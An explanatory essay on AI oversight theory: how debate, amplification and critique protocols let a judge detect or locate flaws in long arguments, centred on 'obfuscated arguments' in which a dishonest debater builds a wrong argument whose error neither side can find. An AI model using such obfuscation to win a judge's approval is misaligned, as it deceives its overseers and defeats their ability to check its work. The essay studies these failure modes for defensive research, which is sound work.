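# Knowing that an argument is flawed and knowing where: two guarantees for AI oversight

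## Two things an overseer can learn about a flawed argument

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Supervision becomes especially difficult once a system outperforms the people responsible for it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the world's best Go players and whose moves are hard for a person to judge. They want the overseer, meaning the human (or weaker but trusted model) who rules on the system's work, to reach a verdict as good as one made with an understanding of every reason behind the output and unlimited time to reflect.

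An overseer with all the necessary skill can still fail because there is too much text to check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider a language model that drafts laws and contracts. A lawyer can judge a single clause, but one misplaced comma can cost millions, and no developer can pay experts to read every page of every draft the model produces in training.

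An overseer who can check only a few steps of a long argument might hope to learn either that it contains an error somewhere or which step fails. Much of the theory of AI oversight concerns the difference between the two. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

### Debate, amplification and critique

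*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed setting two AI systems against each other. Each commits to an answer to the same question, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each side gains by exposing flaws in the other's argument. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument, not every consideration for and against every destination. Debate rests on the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is right, the line that two strong opponents chose to argue is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue. The paper treats the conjecture as an empirical matter that may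 hold in some settings and fail in others.

Amplification, the best-known form of recursive decomposition, has no opponent. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains to reproduce the combined answer, so the next round starts with slightly better assistants. Each subquestion goes to an independent copy, which, unlike a debater, has no position to defend. But nobody in the basic scheme is assigned to look for errors, so a wrong subanswer carries into the combined answer unless the person combining them notices it. The experiments covered five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points, and a hand-written program did the splitting in place of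 a human. They are decent evidence that the training loop works but, as Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei point out, no evidence about whether people can split real problems well.

Critique is the loosest of the three. A model writes down what is wrong with an output, perhaps one of its own, and a person weighs the criticism. A critique may point to a particular step or describe the problem only in general terms. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) measured separately how well a model tells good outputs from bad ones and how well it states a flaw that a human then checks, a distinction close to the one between detecting an error and locating it.

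How well any of these methods works with real models and people is unsettled. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It reports that CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques, improved individual people's performance, but the human-AI team did no better than the model alone. It also reports that debate has helped mainly where the debaters know things that the judge does not.

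### An argument as a tree

Theorists model an argument as a tree with the main claim at the top. The argument's author splits that claim into q subclaims, splits each of those into q more, and continues for d levels, until the overseer can settle each remaining claim with one check. The tree has width q and depth d, and its bottom level holds q<sup>d</sup> claims. With ten subclaims per split and six levels, that is a million claims.

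In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), all parties agree at the start on a simple rule that computes the truth of a claim from the truth of its subclaims. The rule may be a logical AND, where the claim holds if every subclaim holds. It may also be less strict, as in the paper's example of a statistical assumption that counts as justified if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. The AI systems usually write out only the branches of the tree of claims that the debate visits.

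The same theory models the overseer as an oracle, a box that takes a question and returns yes or no without revealing how it decided. The theory counts how many questions the oracle is asked. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an informal account of this line of work, explains that the AI systems may predict a human's answers as often as they like, and only the questions that the judge puts to a human count. Checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take q<sup>d</sup> questions, more than the overseer can answer.

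The PCP theorem, a result in complexity theory, shows how to rewrite certain proofs so that a checker who reads only three randomly chosen bits gets real evidence about whether the whole proof is valid. But it applies only when there is a precise description of what counts as a correct step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that the theorem is false in general when the steps depend on a black box, such as human judgement. They use competition between two AI systems in place of the missing description.

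Unlike an oracle, real overseers also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes a check that passes a false claim from a check that the human carries out wrongly, and states its guarantees in terms of how often each happens. The definitions below assume that the overseer's few checks are correct, so in practice they describe a best case.

A good protocol is both complete and sound. Completeness means that a correct answer, argued honestly, wins whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a wrong answer does not win, whatever its author does. The 2023 definition states both properties as bounds on probability. If the true answer is yes, the honest debater must obtain a "yes" verdict with probability at least c, where c is more than one half, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the true answer is no, no strategy may obtain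 a "yes" with probability above s, where s is less than one half. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s. A protocol needs both properties because a judge could achieve perfect soundness by rejecting everything, or perfect completeness by accepting everything.

### Non-acceptance, detection and location

Soundness concerns the verdict and doesn't specify what the overseer has learned by the end, so it helps to distinguish three guarantees.

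The weakest guarantee is non-acceptance. The overseer does not approve a flawed argument, or the training process does not reward it, but the overseer may not learn that it is flawed. With a detection guarantee, the overseer learns that the argument is flawed, though not necessarily which step fails. With a location guarantee, the overseer is also shown a particular failing step that is small enough for them to check.

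*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of successfully locating a flaw. One AI system submits a large software change, and a second reviews it and disputes the value that one function returns. The first AI traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes a single call to a library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. A human can look up the version number in a minute, without understanding the rest of the change.

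An overseer who locates an error by checking a step and seeing it fail also knows that the argument is flawed, and so has grounds not to accept it as it stands. Without that check, the overseer has only one AI system's argument and another's claim that, say, step 412 is wrong.

These implications do not hold in reverse. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in that 2025 paper, rejects some correct arguments. When small errors in the subclaims could overturn the conclusion, the protocol cannot tell a correct argument from a flawed one, and it errs on the side of rejection. An overseer therefore cannot infer from a rejection that the argument is flawed. An overseer can also detect a flaw without locating it. Someone with independent proof that a conclusion is false knows that some step in the argument for it must fail, but may not know which. The standard example comes from number theory, where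 fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding a factor.

### A flawed argument and a false conclusion

Suppose an AI system moves customer records from an old database to a new one in eight stages. It then argues that the new database holds as many records as the old one, because each stage passed on as many records as it received. If stage three dropped two records and stage six duplicated two others, the totals match, so the conclusion is true. The argument is still flawed, because two of its eight steps are false.

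If the totals differ, at least one of the eight steps must be false, because eight true steps would guarantee equal totals. A false conclusion therefore proves that the argument is flawed, though a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

Most of the formal results concern the answer, not the argument. The 2023 definition of soundness covers cases where the true answer is no, and the main soundness theorem of Li and colleagues assumes that the first debater has answered the top-level question wrongly. Neither covers a debater who gives the right answer for bad reasons. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that the theorems about prover-estimator debate concern whether the prover's claims are correct, and that honesty, which the agenda treats as a weaker property, still needs a formal definition.

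How much the difference matters depends partly on how the tree combines subclaims into the main claim. If the main claim is true exactly when all its subclaims are true, one false subclaim makes the main claim false, and the difference disappears. Under a majority vote the difference remains, since a claim supported by 66 of 99 papers still has a majority without one of them. It also remains in ordinary arguments like the one about the database, where the steps are enough to establish the conclusion but the conclusion could be true without them. The two cancelling errors don't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the totals match, but they do matter to someone who plans to run the same eight stages on the next customer's data.

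### Knowing that a flaw exists and finding it

The gap between detecting a flaw and locating it reflects a general distinction in the theory of computation between decision problems, which require determining whether something exists, and search problems, which require finding it. Searching is never easier in any important sense, because finding the object also shows that it exists.

Finding where a flaw is is often about as hard as knowing that one exists, because yes-or-no answers can guide a search. Someone who can tell whether any given stretch of an argument contains a flaw can check the first half, then half of whichever half is flawed, and so on. An eight-step argument takes three checks, and a million-step argument takes about twenty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on standard conversions from search to decision when they say that their results for yes-or-no problems extend to problems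 with longer answers.

Halving requires a verdict on every part, however, and an overseer often has a verdict only on the whole. In the database case, comparing the old total with the new one shows whether anything went wrong overall. But if the stages deleted their intermediate files, there is no total after stage four to check, and the overall comparison doesn't show which half contains the error. Li and colleagues write that identifying which subproblems are wrong may take far more computation than creating the subproblems did. This favours a dishonest author, who only has to create them.

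### Eight steps, one of them wrong

Suppose the old database holds 10,000 records, the new one holds 9,998, and exactly one of the eight stages is at fault. The intermediate files are gone. The overseer can still find out whether a given stage works by testing its code, but each test takes a day and she has only one day. The argument forms a tree of width two and depth three.

Suppose first that she has not seen the totals and has only a guarantee of non-acceptance. The protocol does not accept the argument, so she does not switch to the new database. She cannot tell anyone that records are missing, because every record may have arrived and the AI system may just have argued for this in a way the protocol does not allow. The sensible next step is to ask for a better argument.

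Once she has the totals, she has detection, meaning she knows that the conclusion is false and that a stage has failed. She can go back to the old database, and if the AI system is in training, she can mark its answer wrong. If she chooses a stage at random for her one check, she has a one in eight chance of finding the faulty one. With unlimited days, she would need four and a half checks on average to find it. Seven times out of eight, her single check finds a stage that works, which is also what she would see if the whole argument were sound.

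No individual step looks bad, either, since each has a seven-in-eight chance of being correct. Someone who treated these chances as independent and multiplied them would give the conclusion a probability of about 34%, even though the totals have already shown that it is false. She knows that the eight steps can't all be correct, but this gives her little reason to doubt any particular one. The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues applies the same arithmetic to an argument with q subclaims. When neither debater can do better than guess where the single flaw lies, the honest estimate is that each subclaim has a 1/q chance of being false.

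A chain in which every step must hold is also the worst case for spot checks, because if only one of its n steps is wrong, a random check has a 1/n chance of finding it. Li and colleagues compare this with the majority vote over published papers. If an AI system claims that two-thirds of the papers support an assumption when no majority does, at least a quarter of the papers it cites in support must be bad. Checking one of those papers at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one, however many papers there are.

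If somebody knows where the fault is and tells the overseer, her job becomes much easier. In the simplest protocol in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the first AI system writes out every step, the second points to one, and the judge decides after asking a human at most one question. Here the second system points to stage six, and the overseer spends her day checking it. When an argument is too long to write out, Irving and colleagues have the first system commit to a result at the midpoint and let the second choose which half to dispute. The first system has to state how many records existed after stage four, then after stage two or stage six, depending on which half is disputed. Three rounds narrow the dispute to a single stage.

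Those three rounds save work only if the opponent can tell which half contains the error. An opponent who guesses has a one in eight chance of picking the right half in all three rounds, which is no better than the overseer choosing a stage at random.

Once she has seen stage six fail, she can have it repaired, run the migration again and look for other places where the company uses the same code. She still has not examined the other seven stages. In this example, the new totals will show whether the repair brought the count back to 10,000, but two further errors that cancel each other out would not change them.

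## Obfuscated arguments: an error both sides know of and neither can find

In the database example, the overseer could find the fault with one check because the second AI system knew that stage six had failed. In the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, the opponent knows only that something has failed. Li and colleagues call these arguments a major obstacle in the earlier theory of debate.

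Geoffrey Irving and others had raised the general worry some years earlier that a debater's best move may take more computation than any debater has. The new finding in 2020 was that people arguing in ordinary English could often create this problem, with arguments that looked much like honest ones.

### The physics debates

Barnes, Christiano and their collaborators tested the 2018 debate protocol on physics problems, with human debaters and judges. Their first judges, hired online, were often inattentive. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. These judges could follow an argument but couldn't solve the problem themselves, much like an overseer facing a more capable AI system.

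At first, dishonest debaters had simpler ways to win. They avoided precise answers, shifted the meaning of ambiguous words, or made true statements that were misleading when combined. The researchers changed the rules to deal with each tactic. Debaters had to set out explicit claims, each round ended with one disputed claim chosen to pursue further, and the winner of the last round won the debate. One tactic still worked under the new rules, and the researchers had no fix for it.

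The dishonest debater supports a wrong answer with a tree of subquestions. In one tree, the answer "it speeds up" rests on two subquestions, both answered yes. A tree is flawed if some answer doesn't follow from the answers beneath it, or if one is clearly worse than the honest alternative. Barnes and Christiano give examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and report that they could build such a tree for every physics question they had been studying. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every node. At the early splits, they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained it.

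A reader who commented on the ball problem noticed that the honest debater had doubted every component equally, as would someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The honest debater had detected the error but had no information about where it was.

The evidence consists of worked examples, not a measured success rate. The same reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The researchers were also less sure how much the tactic adds in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many other ways to confuse matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the 2020 experiments as a sign that training may tend towards obfuscation in some settings. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on the same human debates, not on trained models.

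### An honest argument that looks the same

Barnes and Christiano set several conditions for an obfuscated argument:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of flawed steps makes the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that no simple way of working through it is likely to reach a flawed step.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

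They then describe an honest argument that a judge can't tell from this one. Both debaters know its conclusion is correct, but it depends on so many steps that a few errors could overturn it. A random search would be unlikely to find such errors if they existed. The dishonest debater says the argument has enough errors to invalidate it, but that he can't tell where they are.

In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says that errors are unlikely enough for the argument to be trusted, and another who disagrees. Checking a step does little to help the judge tell the two cases apart, because every step of the honest argument passes and so does almost every step of the obfuscated one.

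The researchers drew up honest trees for comparison. Two of them had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree expanded. In the largest disagreement over a claim at the end of a branch, one debater put the probability at about 100% and the other at 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on such claims, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

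The judge must be so confident because of how the debaters are scored. If the debater whose probability was closer to the outcome won, debaters would benefit from being overconfident. On a claim with a 98% chance of being true, a debater who said 99.99% would beat one who said 98% in 98 cases out of 100. The researchers therefore used a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises a confident mistake. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%. The honest debater scores about 0.04 more than her opponent if the claim is true and about 3.7 less if it is false. A judge who weighs these outcomes by her own beliefs will favour the honest debater only if she is more than 98.9% sure of the claim.

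Another honest tree, for a problem about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes before any branch reached a claim that a judge could settle. Its author hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia passages could support one particular node, and expected the honest side to lose if the judge ruled on it. The honest debater would have had to reorganise that part of the argument. A badly prepared honest argument can therefore lose at a particular step even though its conclusion is true.

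Barnes and Christiano considered two possible signs of an obfuscated argument, but honest arguments can have both. The first is that the argument doesn't reflect how its author reached the conclusion, and the second is that it is long and depends on many steps. An honest expert may reach a correct answer through shortcuts and intuition, and must then build a different argument for a judge who doesn't share them. That argument can also be long, and an error at any one of its many nodes could undermine it.

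### Why the bare claim of an error carries no weight

Suppose a judge thinks an argument has a 50% chance of being flawed, and the opponent then says it contains an error somewhere. Debate is zero-sum, so the opponent benefits from saying this whether or not it is true. The opponent is therefore no more likely to say it when the argument is flawed than when it is sound, so the statement isn't evidence of a flaw, and the judge should still put the chance at 50%.

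The opponent can strengthen the claim with evidence that would be hard to produce if the argument were sound, such as a failing step or independent proof that the conclusion is false. In the database example, the totals are such a proof, and the overseer could compare them herself. But in a debate on a question that the judge can't answer, the proof that the conclusion is false may be another long argument, and the other debater can say that it, too, contains an error somewhere.

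An honest debater with a correct argument has one more possible defence. If she can convince the judge that her opponent would have found any flaw, his failure to point to one counts in her favour. Barnes and Christiano therefore add to their account the condition that this defence is unavailable. It may be untrue that the opponent would have found a flaw, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. She may also know it from long experience with similar problems but be unable to convey that experience to the judge.

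In the comments on the post, the same reader suggested a separate debate about whether an argument is of the kind whose errors are hard to find. According to the reply, this was the obvious next step but probably wouldn't always work. After working on many problems, a physicist may sense that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but this sense doesn't break down into steps a judge can check.

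Giving the debaters more time doesn't solve the problem either. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) analysed a simpler model in which both debaters know every relevant fact and the judge will hear only a limited number of them. A dishonest debater may try to stall until that limit is reached. If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has turns to reveal, the honest debater can reveal them all and win. But an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument still doesn't know which step to attack, even with extra turns.

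### A composite number with unknown factors

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge, to illustrate the problem. They imagine a debate about whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

The simplest fast test for whether an odd number N is composite is to divide 2<sup>N−1</sup> by N. If N is prime, the remainder is always 1. For N = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 can't be prime. The calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A few composite numbers pass this test, but more refined versions catch them, and computers can run these tests quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits.

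The honest debater reports that RSA-2048 is composite according to such a test. Her proof that the test is reliable consists of a lemma and an argument that the lemma guarantees that the test's result is correct. The dishonest debater chooses a number X and makes two claims: that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and that it has none above X.

The example is simplest if the search stops at the square root, because a product of two different primes has exactly one prime factor below its square root. For 91, the dishonest debater would claim that there is no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. Exactly one of these claims is false, and with numbers this small anyone can see which. For RSA-2048, the honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false because she has proved that the number is composite. But if her opponent chooses X so that the factor is equally likely to be on either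 side of it, she can only guess which one.

If the honest debater could always name the false half, the dishonest debater would have to split that half again each time. After about a thousand splits, the range would contain a single number, a factor of RSA-2048. A debater who could reliably locate the false claim could therefore factor RSA-2048, and RSA encryption is secure only if factoring such large numbers is infeasible.

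The rules of the 2020 debates do let her state exactly what she knows. Each debater gives the probability of a claim assuming that its author's earlier claims are true. She can therefore give the first claim a 50% probability, and the second a 0% probability if the first is true. This expresses her certainty that the two claims can't both be true, but it gives the judge no step to check.

Her opponent can make the same complaint about her proof, saying that either the lemma is false or it doesn't guarantee the test's verdict, and that he doesn't know which. As the debaters break their arguments down further, each debate reaches a small claim that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. This claim is always correct in the honest argument, and in the dishonest one it is wrong only in the rare case where the debate reaches the actual factor.

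Barnes and Christiano don't think that this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater might persuade the judge that finding an error in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring. Failing to find an error in her proof would then be good evidence that it has none, while failing to find a factor would be weak evidence that none exists. A judge could also learn to reject arguments like the dishonest one. The example establishes that locating an error can require solving a hard computational problem even when detecting it is easy. It doesn't establish that realistic arguments can have this property without looking suspicious. The main evidence for that claim is the physics trees.

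### Finding the wrong line in a proof

Complexity theorists have studied the same gap in mathematical proofs. *Towards a unified complexity theory of total functions* (Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2018) defines a problem called Wrong Proof, which starts with a small circuit that describes a proof far too long to write out. Given a line number, the circuit outputs that line and the numbers of the earlier lines that support it. A circuit with 100 input bits can describe a proof of 2<sup>100</sup> lines, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

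Two known lines of the proof contradict each other. The rules of the system can't lead to a contradiction if every line follows them, so reading those two lines is enough to know that at least one line breaks the rules. The problem is to find such a line. This is the only hard part, since anyone given its number can quickly confirm the error.

Goldberg and Papadimitriou show that a fast method for finding the wrong line would also solve several other families of search problems. One of these uses the pigeonhole principle. If a function has more possible inputs than outputs, two inputs must share an output, but finding such a pair appears to be hard in general. They construct a correct proof that a pair exists and a false proof that none does. The false proof goes through the possible pairs case by case, and any error in it immediately reveals a matching pair, so anyone who could find the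 error could solve the original problem. Factoring, the problem in the RSA-2048 example, also belongs to versions of the class of problems that reduce to Wrong Proof.

Binary search would isolate the wrong line in about 100 rounds, but in the case-by-case proof each round would require determining whether any pair up to that point shares an output. If that were easy, finding such a pair would be easy too.

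These results give qualified support to the claim that it can be easy to detect that a proof has an error but hard to locate it. The underlying problems are widely believed to be hard, but this hasn't been proved. The belief also concerns only the hardest cases, so many wrong proofs may contain errors that are easy to find. And the error is hard to find only for someone searching the proof, whose author may well know where it is. In an obfuscated argument, the author doesn't know either, so questioning the author won't reveal it.

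### How far random checking goes

If nobody knows where the error is, the overseer can check steps at random. Suppose an argument has 100,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and she has time to check 1,000. Her chance of finding the error is 1%. If she initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or to have one error, finding no error in 1,000 checks should lower her estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 50% to about 49.7%. She would need to check 95,000 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the error.

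Shah and colleagues note that an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess where the error is. As in the database example, an opponent who is only guessing does no better than the overseer's own random checks.

Random checks work much better when errors are common. If 5% of the steps are wrong, the overseer has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error in 59 random checks, because the probability of missing every time is 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or just under 5%. This is true whether the argument has 100,000 steps or 100 million. If she began with even odds between a sound argument and one with this many errors, finding no errors in 59 checks should lower her estimated probability that the argument is flawed to less than 5%.

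| Wrong steps | Random checks | Chance of finding an error | Estimated chance of a flaw after clean checks, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 49.7% |
| 5% | 59 | 95% | 4.6% |

Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would have exposed its flaws. This holds when the argument is small enough for the search to find even a single error, or robust enough to stay correct unless many steps fail. They think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this small or robust. Later work develops the idea of robustness as stability, a measure of how easily small errors in the subclaims change the verdict.

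An overseer with enough resources to check nearly every step would hardly need a debate, because both debaters could write out their entire arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) similarly states that expanding the whole debate would expose an obfuscated argument as false, but that debaters with limited computing power may reach a different result. The sketch names this as the primary way debate could fail to match the fuller process it is supposed to approximate.

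### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

Debate originally seemed able to settle much harder problems. The 2018 theory showed that a judge with limited time could settle any problem in the large class PSPACE, and Barnes and Christiano's group extended this to a larger class, NEXP, by adding cross-examination. An argument for such a problem might have 2<sup>100</sup> steps at its lowest level, while the debate follows a single path of 100 splits. But both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always work out which path leads to the error.

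Nobody expected real AI systems to have unlimited computing power, but the hope was that they would have learned concepts that let them work through enormous arguments without examining every step. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. They write that if the debaters can perform only a number of steps polynomial in the size of the question, an overseer can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

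MA is short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin writes a single proof of manageable length, and Arthur checks it in limited time, using random coin tosses. If the claim is true, some proof convinces Arthur with probability at least two-thirds, and if it is false, no proof convinces him with probability above one-third. There is no opponent and no exchange of arguments. Theorists generally believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it.

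This limit arises roughly because an honest debater can vouch for an argument only if she could have found a flaw in it. Without a special way of finding flaws, she has to check the steps, and her computing power limits how many she can check. An argument that short can be written out in full, so Arthur could check it without a debate. He can use coin tosses to sample the steps of a robust argument instead of reading them all. Barnes and Christiano present this as an analogy, not as a proven theorem about every possible debate protocol. Li and colleagues say prover-estimator debate has since made progress on problems that split into subproblems stably enough.

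One reader proposed that both debaters write out their complete arguments at the start and then quote passages from each other's. The honest debater could then point to a contradiction or an unsupported statement. According to the reply, this would work and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But it works only for arguments short enough to write down, so it stays within the complexity class MA.

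This limit mattered in the physics debates because experts know many things that they can't prove to a layperson step by step. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can support that confidence, in a reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson could verify. An expert's concepts make the reasoning compact, but the expert may trust them because of long experience rather than any argument from simpler principles.

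An AI system could be in the same position. It might have learned patterns that let it quickly recognize that an answer is wrong, while its opponent defends the answer with an argument that doesn't use those patterns. The system's knowledge would then help it reject the conclusion but not find the faulty step. Even if the system could have found any flaw in an argument of this kind, it might be unable to convince the judge that it could have.

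Amplification can have the same problem without a dishonest debater. In a comment under the post, one author explained that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. The resulting tree can lead to a wrong answer and still look like one that leads to a right answer, unless somebody unpacks all of it.

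## Debate protocols that search for the failing step

An obfuscated argument works because the opponent cannot say where the error is. Several protocols still give the overseer a location guarantee, but only by assuming that the opponent can find the error. The earliest assumes that the opponent has unlimited computing power, while later ones assume only that the opponent can redo the work behind the argument.

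### Picking the false subclaim at every level

In recursive debate, one debater, Alice, splits her claim into q subclaims, and the other, Bob, picks one he says is false. Alice then splits that subclaim, and they continue for d levels until the judge checks a single claim at the bottom of the tree.

Suppose Alice's main claim is false and each of her splits is valid, meaning the subclaims would establish the claim above them if they were all true. At least one subclaim must then be false. If Bob picks a false one, Alice has to defend a false claim one level down, and after d correct picks the judge checks a false claim and sees it fail. If the main claim is true and Alice argues honestly, every subclaim is true and none of Bob's picks can make her lose.

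Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must then give a count for each half of the range, and claims 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 up. Bob disputes the 11. Alice keeps splitting the disputed range and Bob keeps picking the part he disputes, which narrows it to 75–99, 88–99, 88–93, 91–93 and finally 91, which Alice has counted as a prime. The judge, who has only had to add pairs of numbers until this point, divides 91 by 7 and rules for Bob.

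To find out which problems such debates can settle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program, H, whose running time is polynomial in the length of the question. With no debaters, H can settle the problems in the class P. If Alice may supply evidence x for H to check, the class grows to NP. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins when some x makes H accept whatever y Bob chooses, or ∃x ∀y H(question, x, y) in logical notation. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for all". By a standard theorem, formulas of this kind with polynomially many exchanges can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. If both sides play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the formula is true, so such debates can settle every problem in PSPACE.

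PSPACE includes simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps and finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns. The theorem limits the judge's computation but not the debaters', and playing a debate perfectly can require a lot of computation. To choose the right half in the prime-counting debate, Bob must know how many primes each half contains. For numbers of up to n bits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps. At 200 bits, that is about 10<sup>30</sup> steps, while the judge does only about 200 additions and one primality test. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

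### What cross-examination adds

A debater can also avoid refutation by changing what a claim meant. In the human debates about physics, a claim and its supporting argument had to fit into 250 characters, which left unfamiliar concepts vague. A dishonest debater could wait to see which part of the argument the opponent attacked and then choose the most convenient interpretation.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, answer this with cross-examination. Bob may question a copy of Alice from the point when she made a statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, and Bob can quote its answers to the judge. Alice must either settle every detail in advance, which lets Bob attack the faulty one, or risk having her copies contradict one another. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers designed games that approximate this, including one between teams of two.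 With a language model, deleting the later messages from its context is enough.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but take a computer at most exponential time to check. Suppose a short rule describes a network of 2<sup>100</sup> points, and Alice claims that three colours are enough to paint the points so that no two linked points match. Without cross-examination, Bob names a link and Alice makes up two different colours for its ends. With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice about one end and another copy about the other. Neither copy knows which link he is testing, so their answers have to come from a single colouring that Alice fixed in advance. If no proper colouring exists, at least one link in hers has matching ends, and Bob can show this to the judge with two questions.

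Bob still has to name that link, and cross-examination stops Alice from moving the error but doesn't tell him where it is. Barnes and colleagues recognised this as their next problem. Their rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could win with a very large argument that was slightly wrong.

### Guessing the way down

If Bob knows only that the main claim is false, he can pick subclaims at random. Suppose an argument splits each claim into four subclaims over five levels, giving 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 claims at the bottom. Suppose also that exactly one of those is false and that every claim depends on all of its subclaims. Bob then has a one in four chance of picking the false subclaim at each level, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right five times in a row. With q subclaims per split and d levels, his chance is 1/q<sup>d</sup>.

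Repeating the debate doesn't rescue this blind descent. Bob would need 3,067 attempts for a 95% chance of reaching the false claim, about three times the number of claims at the bottom. Partial knowledge helps a great deal:

| Bob's chance of a correct pick at each level | Chance of reaching the false claim in one debate | Debates for a 95% chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (guessing) | 0.1% | 3,067 |
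| 50% | 3.1% | 95 |
| 90% | 59% | 4 |

Even a skilled opponent finds the error less often as the tree gets deeper, because he has to pick correctly at every level. With 20 levels instead of five, a Bob who is right 90% of the time at each level reaches the error in only 12% of debates. The table also assumes that his picks in one debate are independent of his picks in the others. If he is confidently wrong about one split, he will fail there in every debate.

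Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest author can keep Bob close to guessing. The author looks for a subclaim that an honest debater might plausibly make and that is substantial enough to support the answer. The subclaim should probably be true if the author's answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The author then defends the subclaim in the same way, and so on down the tree. After many rounds, the author is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Since each subclaim has about even odds of being false, an opponent who knows that the answer is wrong still can't tell whether the error lies in the subclaim or in the rest of the argument.

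Tracing a mistake in amplification requires the same level-by-level search. If a person learns independently that her combined answer is wrong, she has to choose which subquestion to expand at each level. If the model can't identify which subanswer is wrong, her odds of finding the mistake are the same as Bob's. Barnes and Christiano therefore describe the problem as a possible limit on both debate and amplification.

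Li and colleagues restrict the arguments Alice may use so that a weighted version of guessing is worthwhile. The other way to improve Bob's odds is to ensure he can work out the right pick.

### When both sides can rerun the computation

Before anyone proposed AI debate, computer scientists had studied a case where the opponent can always find the failing step. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) consider a client who hires two or more cloud servers to run the same program. The client should get the right answer without running the whole program, as long as at least one server is honest.

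Suppose the program takes 1,024 steps, and two servers start from the same data but report different results. The client asks each for the contents of the program's memory after step 512. If these match, the disagreement arose later; if not, it arose at or before that step. If the two records differ from step 700 onwards, they match at step 512, differ at 768, match at 640 and differ at 704. Six more questions, about steps 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699, leave the client with one agreed state after step 699 and two different states after step 700. The client runs step 700 and sees which server got it wrong. It has needed ten rounds of questions and run one step itself, instead of all 1,024. A program of a million steps would take twenty rounds.

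Nobody in this procedure has to know where the error is. The honest server reports what it computed, and the client compares the two records to find where they disagree. In a recursive debate, however, an honest Bob has to pick out the flawed step himself, and he can pick the wrong one.

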